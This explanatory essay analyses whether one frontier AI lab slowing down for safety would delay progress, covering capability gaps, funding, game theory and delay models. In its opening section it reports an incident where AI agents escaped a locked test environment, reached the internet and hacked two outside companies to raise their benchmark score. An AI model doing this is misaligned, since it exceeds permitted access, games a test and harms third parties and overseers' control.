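# Why one AI lab's slowdown for safety is unlikely to halt progress while well-funded rivals continue

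## The claim and the argument for it

Many people who work on AI believe that no single company can stop the technology's advance by slowing down. Several companies build systems of nearly equal ability and each has the money to keep going, so if one held back for safety, the others would probably continue. Companies give this as a reason for continuing to build systems they themselves call dangerous. AI researchers who want governments to step in use the same reasoning to argue for limits on all the companies at once.

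### What frontier developers do, and why one might slow down

The frontier is the highest level of AI capability any developer has reached at a given time, including in unreleased models. A frontier developer (or lab) is a company that trains models at or near that level, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Training means running a model through enormous amounts of text and practice tasks and adjusting its billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. This takes compute, which means the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. AI companies spend most of their money on compute, according to an analysis by Emberson and Edelman of the research group Epoch AI, cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). AI and cloud companies have announced data-centre investments worth hundreds of billions of dollars, according to the *International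 AI Safety Report 2026*.

Capability research, which includes training runs, is meant to make models able to do more. Safety work is meant to make models behave as intended (researchers call this "alignment") and to prevent serious harm from them. A developer that slows down for safety does less capability research for a while, or does it more slowly, so that safety work can catch up.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for wanting this. One is that AI systems now do a growing share of the work of building their successors, which has sped up progress and could outrun people's ability to understand and control the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported in June 2026 that the company's model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code it put into production. The other reason is an incident that OpenAI made public that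 July. Its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a cybersecurity test. The incident caused little damage, but Amodei worries that a group of more capable agents with the same faults could cause a great deal, perhaps within 6 to 12 months.

Slowing down helps only if the developer has a use for the time. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because that year's models were too weak to show the faults that matter. He says current models offer much to study, and he believes an extra year or two before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

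### Kinds of slowdown, kinds of result

"Slowing down" can mean several different things. The mildest is a release delay, in which a developer holds back a finished model but continues its research and training. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos, a model able to find and exploit hidden flaws in widely used software, giving access only to a consortium of companies and organisations that build or maintain critical software. A release delay does not lower the frontier, because the frontier includes unreleased models, but it may hold back the followers. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* (2026) pointed out that delaying general release slows copying by rivals, so a cautious release policy can also protect a company's lead.

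In a capability pause, a developer stops frontier training or capability research for a time. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) writes that a lab could stop only its frontier training runs, or could also stop small-scale experiments aimed at capability. This is a large difference, because a lab that keeps experimenting can end its pause with better methods and make up some of the lost time. Irving would move the idle staff to alignment and product work, so the company would still have something to sell. He also defends conditional pauses, in which training resumes if rivals do not join.

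Pauses so far have been partial. In August 2026, OpenAI paused parts of the development of its Astra model but still planned to release it (Axios' *AI+*, 2026). *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) noted a two-week training pause after the Hugging Face break-in. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) summed up the position of OpenAI and Anthropic that month as "neither is stopping". The industry prefers the word "pacing", which means something weaker than a pause. Amodei says it means taking enough time to align and safeguard each model and letting outside evaluators confirm the work, not halting model training.

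A developer could also leave the field. The essayist Scott Alexander calls this type of plan "stop unilaterally, raise awareness" (SURA). Vitalik Buterin's *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) defines it as a plan for individual employees, who quit a company they think reckless and explain why to the media and governments. A whole company could do the same by closing its frontier programme. But rivals could then hire its researchers and rent its chips, so its exit might slow the frontier less than a long pause would.

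A slowdown could have three different results. The frontier halts if nobody goes beyond the present level. It is delayed if developers reach each further level later than they otherwise would have. The risk falls if serious harm becomes less likely. Delay and lower risk can each happen without the other, though people often treat them as the same thing. Anthropic warns that a slowdown which lets the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe", which would be a delay with more risk. AI Impacts' *Let’s think about slowing down AI* lists other arguments against equating the two, including that safety work may be most useful just before dangerous systems arrive, so time gained earlier is worth less. A lab can also lower the risk without delaying anyone, by publishing a good safety method that its rivals then adopt.

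The claim that one lab's slowdown would not halt progress is modest. The slowdown could still delay progress by several months, and the claim does not address whether it would make the world safer.

### The argument in steps

The case for the claim has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Several developers are close to the same capability.
2. What one developer leaves undone, the others soon do.
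3. The others do not slow down in response.
4. So one developer's slowdown delays the frontier little and does not halt it.

The first premise is about the lead, meaning the time a follower would need, at its current pace, to reach the leader's present capability. The second is about replaceability, the degree to which others would soon do what one developer leaves undone. This second premise can be false even when the labs are close together. Suppose a follower stays three months behind only because it imitates the leader's products, reads its papers and hires its staff. Such help is called spillover. If the leader stops, most of this help ends, and the follower may need much longer than three months to catch up. A close follower also can't replace the leader if it can't pay for the next training run, which is why the claim is about well-funded rivals.

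Premise 3 concerns what rivals choose to do, not what they are able to do. The main evidence for it is testimony. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development across the whole frontier. The statement describes every company and country as under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

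Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, observe that the leading labs could in theory slow down at any time, but that competition, profit and a White House anxious to stay ahead of China all push against it. These pressures remained even after the heads of several labs called for a slowdown in September 2026. In *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations adds pressure from the stock market, noting that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars (OpenAI has since postponed its sale), and that AI stocks fell in the week of the calls. In February 2026, Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause unilaterally. A Future of Life Institute report, covered in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*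 (2026), found that the largest AI companies had weakened key commitments.

This is decent evidence about how the labs see their own position. It is weaker evidence about what they would do if a leading rival stopped, because it relies on forecasts rather than observed behaviour, and because companies that want to keep building benefit from the belief that stopping alone is useless. Anthropic's own version of the conclusion deserves the same caution. The company wrote in *When AI builds itself* that a pause by one lab is "achievable immediately, but accomplishes much less", since it would change which lab leads without creating the wider deliberation that the company thinks is missing.

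How much the conclusion amounts to depends on who slows down. Take first a sole leader that is three years ahead of everyone else. Premise 1 is false of it. If it stops, the frontier stands still until somebody else covers those three years of work, and "delays the frontier little" is simply wrong. (Even then the halt is temporary, unless the followers stop too.)

If a lab with a three-month lead pauses for a year and its nearest follower keeps its pace, the frontier stands still for about three months, then advances again about three months behind where it would have been. During the other nine months, the lab falls behind without delaying the frontier further. Whether a three-month delay counts as "little" depends on what people could do with the time, and the answer isn't obvious at the speed of progress in 2026.

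When a lab in third place pauses, the frontier at first advances as fast as before, because other companies set it. The pause can slow the frontier only indirectly. The leaders might feel less pressure from behind or miss ideas they would have borrowed from the lab, or the lab might have been about to overtake them.

### The further step

Many people go on to add a fifth step:

5. So the developer should not slow down.

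Step 5 doesn't follow from step 4 without further premises about what the lab achieves by continuing and what it owes to other people. A small delay might be worth what the lab gives up for it, and a pause might do good in other ways, for instance by giving the lab's researchers time to fix a fault in its models.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a careful company can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company did not exist, because rivals copy its safety methods and compete with it for staff who care about safety. He concedes that a company has more of this influence when it is in the lead, and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Steps 1 to 4 bear on whether a stop is feasible. He argues separately that it is undesirable because authoritarian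 states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and safe development is possible.

Others reject the step. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that the burden of proof is on the builder, who needs "a damn good reason" to keep making something that might kill everyone. Buterin objects to the plan that Alexander wants to keep available, in which the more careful companies accelerate to gain a lead and then use that lead to work on safety. He thinks that in practice this is the same policy as an openly nationalist race. All of these writers could accept steps 1 to 4 and still disagree about step 5.

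### The prisoner's dilemma

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (July 2026) described a consensus among the people building AI that progress may soon require a slowdown, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". Axios explained that AI may be safer if everyone slows down together, but that any lab or country that slows alone risks losing commercially, strategically and technologically.

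A prisoner's dilemma is a game in which each of two players does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both refuse. The table ranks each lab's outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with lab A's rank first.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B keeps racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A slows down** | 3, 3 (both gain safety, neither loses ground) | 1, 4 (A falls behind, B leads) |
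| **Lab A keeps racing** | 4, 1 (A leads, B falls behind) | 2, 2 (neither gains ground, both run the risk) |

Lab A can reason that it does better by racing whatever Lab B does. If B slows down, racing gives A its best outcome instead of its second best. If B races, racing gives A its third-best outcome instead of its worst. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets its third-best outcome, when both could have had their second best by slowing down.

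Axios's description gives only part of this ranking. It puts slowing together above racing together, and slowing alone at the bottom. A prisoner's dilemma also requires that each lab prefer racing alone (4) to slowing together (3). A lab whose leaders take the danger seriously might not have that preference. If those two numbers are swapped, the game becomes an assurance game, or stag hunt, in which each lab does best to slow down if its rival does.

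The labs' statements partly fit both games. Martin reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down "without some assurance" that the other would not take advantage. In a strict prisoner's dilemma, that assurance would be useless, because a lab would race even if it were certain its rival would not. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so, which fits the assurance game. But it also calls the incentive to quietly defect "enormous", because a developer that continued while others paused could gain the lead, which fits the prisoner's dilemma. In both games, a lab that expects its rival to race does best by racing, so both support premise 3 as long as the labs expect each other to race.

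The table describes what a lab loses by slowing down, whereas steps 1 to 4 describe the effect on the frontier. The claim that a lab would lose too much by stopping is separate from the claim that its stopping would make no difference, and either can be true without the other. A lab with a patient owner and no interest in market share could easily withstand a pause, but its rivals might still carry on. A lab years ahead of the field might find a long pause ruinous even though the pause would hold the frontier back for years. The game doesn't specify how far apart the labs are or how quickly one could take another's place, and premises 1 and 2 depend on both.

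## How close the leading developers are to one another

Premise 1, that several developers are close to the same capability, is easier to check than the other two because outsiders test every important model within days of its release. The tests support it well for OpenAI and Anthropic. The measured gap for Google, Meta and SpaceXAI has ranged from two weeks to eight months, depending on the date and the test. The gap for the best Chinese developers is probably between four and seven months.

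### Turning test scores into months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as programming problems or exam questions, that each model attempts under similar conditions. Once the best models get nearly everything right, a benchmark can no longer separate them, so researchers combine many benchmarks of different difficulty. One such combination is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). For every benchmark in it, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from its general capability:

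expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − d)))

Here C is the model's capability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Epoch estimates these numbers together from all the results. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixed it by assigning a score of 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, from August 2025. When the index launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling in the length of the tasks models could complete.

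Two common methods convert a gap in points into a gap in time. One is to count the months between the date any model first beat the follower's score and the follower's release. The other is to divide the gap by the frontier's rate of improvement. Epoch AI puts that rate at 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals about 26 days.

The two methods can give quite different results. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) compared closed models with open-weight ones, whose developers publish the model's internal numbers so that anyone can run it. It found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models had trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points. But at 14 points a year, 8 points equals almost seven months. One reason is that the frontier moves in jumps. A strong new model can add several points to the gap overnight,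 while the look-back count grows by only a day. The speed of the frontier also changes. Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast over the past two years as over the two before, so the same gap in points now equals roughly half as many months.

The lead depends on how fast the follower improves, so neither method quite measures it. The look-back figure equals the lead only if the follower improves as fast as the leader did, and a follower with much less compute might be slower.

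### The American labs

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest run at the top, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. The table uses Epoch's scores from mid-2026 and the look-back method, which compares each developer's best model with an earlier model that scored higher.

| Developer | Best model and release date | ECI score | Earlier model with a higher score | Gap at release |
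|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23 | 161.3 | none | none |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5, June 9 | 161.0 | GPT-5.5 Pro, April 23 | 7 weeks |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 19 | 155.1 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 5 | 2 weeks |
| Meta | Muse Spark, April 8 | 154.6 | GPT-5.2 Pro, December 11, 2025 | 4 months |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen3.7-Max, May 19 | 153.2 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 6 months |
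| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.2, June 16 | 152.7 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 18, 2025 | 7 months |
| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | Grok 4.3 Beta, April 17 | 148.9 | GPT-5, August 7, 2025 | 8 months |

Epoch's error ranges are wide. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro is 158 to 170, and the range for Fable 5 is nearly identical, so the index doesn't show which model is better. The gaps also hold only for the day of release. Google was two weeks behind in February, but by mid-June it had released nothing that scored higher, and the gap had grown to more than four months.

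The order changed again in the autumn. On September 4, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first on its Intelligence Index, a combined score, followed by OpenAI, Meta, SpaceXAI, the Chinese companies Moonshot and Z.ai, and Google. A few days later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 were tied on the index at 53 points. By October 23, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had also reached 53, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was ahead at 58, according to Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

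SpaceXAI looks closer to the leaders here than it does in Epoch's table. On one test in the index, which gives models 657 office tasks in simulated business software, Artificial Analysis reported 66.7% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.6 and 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra. Google's climb in seven weeks is a reason not to read much into rank. A lab in seventh place may be training a model that will match the leaders when released.

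### The best Chinese and open-weight models

Every model that has led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) since 2023 came from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months over that period, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Most of the strongest Chinese models are open-weight.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to a post in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026), gave the ECI score of Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro as 162 and wrote that GPT-5.5 Pro had first exceeded that score on April 23, 2026. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out on October 23, which makes the gap six months.

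Epoch's mid-2026 scores confirm the date but not quite the comparison, because they put GPT-5.5 Pro at 161.29, slightly below 162. Epoch recalculates every score as new results come in. DeepSeek-V3.2, for instance, rose from 144.60 in one version of the data to 146.64 in a later one. An upward shift half that size would put GPT-5.5 Pro above 162 and make the comment right. Without any shift, Fable 5 would fall short of 162 too, so the count would start with a model released after June 9, and Moonshot would have been at most four and a half months behind, rather than six.

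The gap almost disappears on the Artificial Analysis index, where Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55, behind only Claude Opus 5.5. The top score on September 9 was 53, so Kimi was at most about six weeks behind the first model to reach its level.

Other estimates are just as far apart. After Moonshot released the earlier Kimi K3 in July, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. He put the gap at a couple of weeks, down from six to eight months, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The American and British governments jointly assessed the same model and put it about six months behind in cyber capabilities, Chris McGuire said in a discussion published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

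DeepSeek's V4 Pro prompted a similar dispute in the spring. The company presented it as roughly equal to current American models, The Decoder reported, but CAISI, a US government testing centre, placed it level with GPT-5, which was eight months older. The Decoder adds that CAISI probably has its own political agenda. DeepSeek claimed less in its technical paper than in its marketing, acknowledging a gap of "approximately 3 to 6 months", according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

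Britain's AI Security Institute found that the best Chinese open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, NDTV reported. In October, Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, put the American lead at about six months, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Jake Sullivan, Ylli Bajraktari Warn of Narrowing Gap in AI Development* (2026). The writer Dan Wang put it at six to nine months in the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November.

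Most estimates of the gap from the government evaluators and Epoch fall between four and eight months, and the shortest estimates rely on a single index, so a gap of a few weeks is hard to believe as a general statement. It is less clear whether the gap is closing. The British institute says it is, CAISI says it is widening, and Edwards and Emberson found the distance between open and closed models slightly larger in May 2026 than in October 2025.

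### What public scores miss

Public indices leave out models that the public can't use. Kimi K3 placed third on the Artificial Analysis index, but the ranking excluded Anthropic's Mythos (RANE, 2026), which selected organisations had been using since April. A public ranking can therefore make the leader look closer to its followers than it is. Followers also have unreleased models, but they probably have more to gain than the leader from releasing a good model immediately.

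Developers can also train their models to do well on particular tests. Epoch sees some evidence that the makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, in which case its own figures understate the gap. Developers choose which results to publish, too. Moonshot published 35 benchmarks with Kimi K3, which beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them and Claude Fable 5 on 12, by the count of scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

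An average score can hide large differences between skills, and a single test can make a developer look further ahead than it is. Moonshot's Kimi K3 took first place in a contest where people vote on which model writes the better web-page code, with 1,679 points to Fable 5's 1,631. But The Decoder reported that it got only about 39% right on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of expert mathematics problems, while some American models came close to 90%.

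The gaps between the American labs also vary by skill. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 tie on the Artificial Analysis index. But in Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, a test of realistic tax work, Fable 5.1 passed 9.6% of attempts and Astra passed 4.8%, slightly fewer than Grok 4.7.

Some gaps between developers' models are deliberate. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), Moonshot measured the model's ability to write working hacking tools and reduced it before release. A low hacking score is therefore weak evidence of what Moonshot's engineers could build.

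Models' skill at AI research matters most to the argument about slowing down, because a lab whose models speed up its own research can pull ahead of the others. General capability indices measure this skill indirectly at best, and a lab has little reason to show its rivals how far ahead it is.

### Two labs, one refutation

Results in mathematics give a rare view of what unreleased models can do. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture that many other results in computer science relied on.

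The hypothesis is about 3-SAT, a logic puzzle with n variables, each either true or false, and a list of conditions that involve three variables each. The task is to decide whether any assignment of true and false meets all the conditions. Trying every assignment takes up to 2^n steps. Cleverer methods are faster, but the hypothesis held that the time must still grow exponentially, like 2^(cn) for some fixed c greater than zero. The refutation consists of methods that run faster than 2^(cn) however small c is.

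OpenAI released its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on October 26 with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounted in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic wrote in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on October 16 with no human input. If that date is right, the model could not have copied the algorithm from anything OpenAI had published. The hypothesis would probably have been refuted that autumn even if one of the two companies had not existed.

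This is good evidence that both labs had models of roughly equal mathematical strength in October, but it doesn't show that they were ten days apart. Once a model can solve a problem, the date of the solution depends on when somebody sets it to work, and either lab might have had the ability for months. There is also a selection effect, because results that two labs reach together get more attention than results that only one lab reaches.

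The two efforts were not fully independent either. Both models learned from the same published mathematics, and both companies hire from the same small group of people. Mathematics is also unusually easy to train for because computers can check proofs automatically, so two labs could be equally good at it and still differ widely in other areas. The case covers only two companies, so it is not evidence that Meta or Moonshot could have done the same.

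### Money and compute

The American developers can afford the next round of training, at least for now. Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, according to Fortune's November report on the company's securities filing. Anthropic also disclosed in the filing about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, equal to 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the quarter, so it can meet those commitments only if it keeps growing fast or raises much more money.

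Google and Meta can draw on the profits of much larger businesses. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, according to Brookings. SpaceX, the parent of SpaceXAI, runs the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. American AI companies also received $285.9 billion in private investment in 2025, according to Stanford AI Index figures reported in CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S*.

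The same count gives China $12.4 billion, though Chinese state funds make the comparison uncertain. Alibaba, one of the biggest Chinese developers, plans to invest about $53 billion over three years. Microsoft spent around $80 billion in 2025 alone.

The difference in compute is also large. Wang estimates that the United States has roughly seven times China's capacity. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest data centres, Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and even its best chips are less energy-efficient.

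Chinese developers are only months behind, which is surprising given how much less compute they have. The White House's explanation for Kimi K3 is that Moonshot trained it on banned American chips in Thailand and on data taken illicitly from leading American labs through "distillation attacks", which use a rival's model to generate training material. If that is true, Moonshot's closeness depends partly on the American labs continuing to advance, and it would be less able to replace a leader than its scores suggest.

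If one American lab stopped, the others would probably carry on because of their spending commitments. Companies order chips and sign power contracts years ahead, and the equipment arrives whatever a competitor decides. A lab that has promised to pay for a data centre has a strong reason to use it. If a rival paused, its customers would need another provider, and their money would help the remaining labs pay their bills.

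The same commitments make stopping expensive. The lab owes the payments whether or not it trains anything, and its revenue depends on customers preferring its models to the alternatives. That preference doesn't last long. GPT-6 Astra, for example, matched Claude Fable 5.1 on the Artificial Analysis index at about 40% of the cost per task. A lab that stopped developing new models for a year would be selling an old model against several generations of newer and cheaper ones.

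A short capability pause would cost much less than that. The lab could use the idle chips to serve customers or do safety work, and it could rent some of them out, quite possibly to a rival. The greater danger is that revenue would not grow as fast as the lab's commitments require. Investors who expected revenue to multiply may not lend to a company that has stopped improving its product. A pause could also weaken rivals that depend on investors. AI stocks fell in September when several labs merely called for a slowdown. If an actual pause by one lab made investors doubt the whole industry, OpenAI and Anthropic would have more trouble raising money than Google or Meta, which can pay from profits.

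## How long the frontier would stall if one lab stopped

If the leading lab stopped, the others would still need time to reach the levels it would have reached. Premise 2, that others soon do what one developer leaves undone, depends on how long that takes. For a leader followed as closely as OpenAI or Anthropic was in 2026, the delay would be a few months on most assumptions, but it could exceed half a year if the remaining labs depended heavily on the one that stopped.

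### A simple model of the delay

Suppose every lab makes one month of progress per month, whatever the others do, and the leader is g months ahead of the second lab. The leader pauses for p months and then resumes at its old speed. If the pause is shorter than the lead, the leader is still in front when it resumes, and the frontier runs p months late from then on. If the pause is longer, the second lab reaches the leader's old level after g months and sets the frontier itself, so the delay stops growing:

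delay = the smaller of p and g

If the leading lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival, a one-month pause by that lab delays the frontier by one month, and a two-year pause delays it by three months. In this model, a pause by any other lab causes no delay.

In practice, the second lab's speed would probably change once the leader stopped. Call its new speed s, where 1 is the old speed, and suppose the leader stops for good. Let T be the distance from the leader's present level to some level people care about, such as a model that can do AI research unaided, in months of progress. The leader would have arrived after T months. The second lab has g + T months of progress to make at speed s, so:

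delay = (g + T) / s − T

Suppose the leading lab stops when it is 3 months ahead of the second lab and 12 months away from a target. At its old speed, the second lab reaches the target in 15 months, a delay of 3 months. If it loses 20% of its speed because it can no longer learn from the leader, it needs 18.75 months, a delay of 6.75 months. If it gains 10% by taking over the leader's staff, chips and customers, the delay is about 1.6 months. The table gives the delay in months for nearer and more distant targets, also with a three-month lead.

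| Second lab's speed after the leader stops | Target 6 months ahead | Target 12 months ahead | Target 24 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of its old speed | 5.25 | 6.75 | 9.75 |
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 110% | 2.2 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured how much one frontier lab's speed depends on another's. Even a modest dependence would matter. If two labs are level and one stops, a 20% loss of speed would make the other three months late for a target 12 months away. If the second lab started three months behind but sped up by 25%, it would reach that target just when the first lab would have.

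### Multiple discovery

The model assumes that the second lab would eventually find whatever the leader would have found. The history of science gives this some support. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, among them calculus, the telephone and the theory of natural selection. They argued that an invention becomes likely once a culture has the parts needed for it, whoever puts them together.

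A list like this can't show how common multiple discovery is, because it leaves out everything that only one person found. But the sociologist Robert Merton argued in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that many discoveries have a single discoverer only because other scientists dropped the same work when they heard that somebody had finished it. This is plausible but hard to test, since nobody knows what those scientists would have found.

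Rediscovery can also take a long time. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and botanists rediscovered them only in 1900. AI labs are much better placed to repeat each other's work, because they start from the same published research, use similar methods and chips, and have thousands of people looking for improvements. October's two refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis are consistent with this.

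Merton also noticed that the physicist Lord Kelvin made at least 32 discoveries that others made too, but it took about 30 other scientists to make them. Each discovery was replaceable, but Kelvin was harder to replace because he did the work of many people. A frontier lab might likewise produce hundreds of small improvements that its rivals could all find themselves, given enough time and staff. If the rivals had been getting those improvements from the lab, they would slow down without it. They would lose much less if labs keep their methods secret, because they would already be doing the work themselves.

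### What rivals learn from the leader

Some people think everyone would slow down if the leader stopped, because followers depend on copying. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil from and worse algorithms and models to steal. Distilling from a stronger model's outputs usually takes fewer resources than discovering how to produce them.

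The argument is weaker for a single lab than for a country. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI didn't, a Chinese developer could distil from OpenAI's models instead. The frontier would then depend on how fast OpenAI progressed, and a lab level with the leader gains little from training on the leader's outputs. Distillation is also better at raising a weaker model to its teacher's level than at taking it beyond.

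But labs can learn from a rival's product without training on its outputs. When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it showed that a model could do much better by working through a problem at length before answering. OpenAI kept the training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of faster progress on three of four measures and attributed it to these "reasoning models". OpenAI's demonstration may therefore have sped up the whole field, although it may have made little difference if other labs were already close to the same idea.

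Labs act as though their ideas would be valuable to rivals. In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, study the pace of its research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, also argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. These claims aren't neutral, because secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial interests. But if McCandlish is right, Anthropic has useful methods that its rivals lack, and those rivals wouldn't slow down for lack of methods they have never had.

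Besides ideas, a lab needs compute to test them and train the final model, and engineers who can make a huge training run work. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's real advantage over China is having about nine times as much AI compute, rather than a few months' lead in research. On that view, a Chinese lab could struggle to replace a leading American lab even if it copied every algorithm, while a second American lab with enough chips could replace the leader without copying much.

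A 20% loss of speed therefore looks high for OpenAI if Anthropic stopped, or for Anthropic if OpenAI stopped. It could be too low for a Chinese developer if every American lab stopped at once. Copying does matter, as the opposing view holds, but the labs that copy most are generally not the ones that would set the frontier next.

### What rivals gain when a lab stops

Rivals could also speed up by taking on what the stopped lab no longer used, most easily its staff. The people most eager to keep building would have the most reason to leave. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* describes Nora Belrose's prediction that if some countries paused AI, their least safety-conscious researchers would go to work for labs in countries that didn't. Moving between two companies in the same city is easier than moving abroad, and California law voids most agreements that would stop an employee from joining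 a competitor.

It would take a lot of hiring to gain 10%, however. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses a simple model in which overall progress comes from more training compute and from better methods. Researchers find better methods by running experiments, so the rate of discovery depends on both labour and the compute available for experiments:

rate of finding better methods ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

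If a lab hires 21% more researchers and its experiment compute stays the same, it finds better methods about 10% faster, because the speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers. Overall progress would rise by less, since it also depends on training compute. Cotra estimates that doubling overall progress through better methods alone would require finding them 2.5 to 3 times as fast, which implies that methods account for half to two-thirds of progress. To speed up overall progress by 10% without extra chips, a lab would therefore have to find better methods 15% to 20% faster, which would take about 32% to 44% more researchers. It could recruit that many from a competitor of similar size that had closed, but this would be much harder if the competitor had only paused and still paid its staff well.

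Whether rivals can get the lab's chips also depends on how it stops. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) gives an example of a company that cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share used to serve customers from 19% to 51%. A paused lab that made this change would keep its chips busy without renting any to rivals, and it might take customers from them by lowering its prices. A lab that went bankrupt or left the field would make both its chips and its customers available to rivals.

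A long pause would probably delay the frontier more than the same lab's closure would. Even after a closure, rivals would take time to benefit, because new staff need months to settle in and new customers' money mostly pays for chips that arrive later.

For comparison, Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of AI companies' compute, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve their successors at an accelerating pace.

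### Compute overhang

The first formula assumes that a paused lab resumes at its old speed, but the lab might go faster for a while. During the pause, chips keep improving and the lab's earlier orders keep arriving, so it could return with far more compute than it used before. People call this unused potential a compute overhang or hardware overhang.

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two extreme cases. In one, progress resumes at the old rate, so a six-month pause leaves the lab six months behind its old schedule. In the other, the lab soon catches up with where it would have been without the pause. AI Impacts thinks the truth lies somewhere between them. If c is the share of the missed progress that the lab quickly recovers, the lasting delay to the frontier becomes:

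delay = the smaller of g and (1 − c) × p

Suppose a lab with a three-month lead pauses for four months. If it recovers none of the missed progress after resuming, it ends up one month behind the second lab, and the frontier is three months late. If it recovers half, it leads by one month, and the lasting delay is two months. If it recovers all of it, it regains its full lead and there is no lasting delay. Catching up therefore reduces both the ground the lab loses by pausing and the pause's effect on the frontier.

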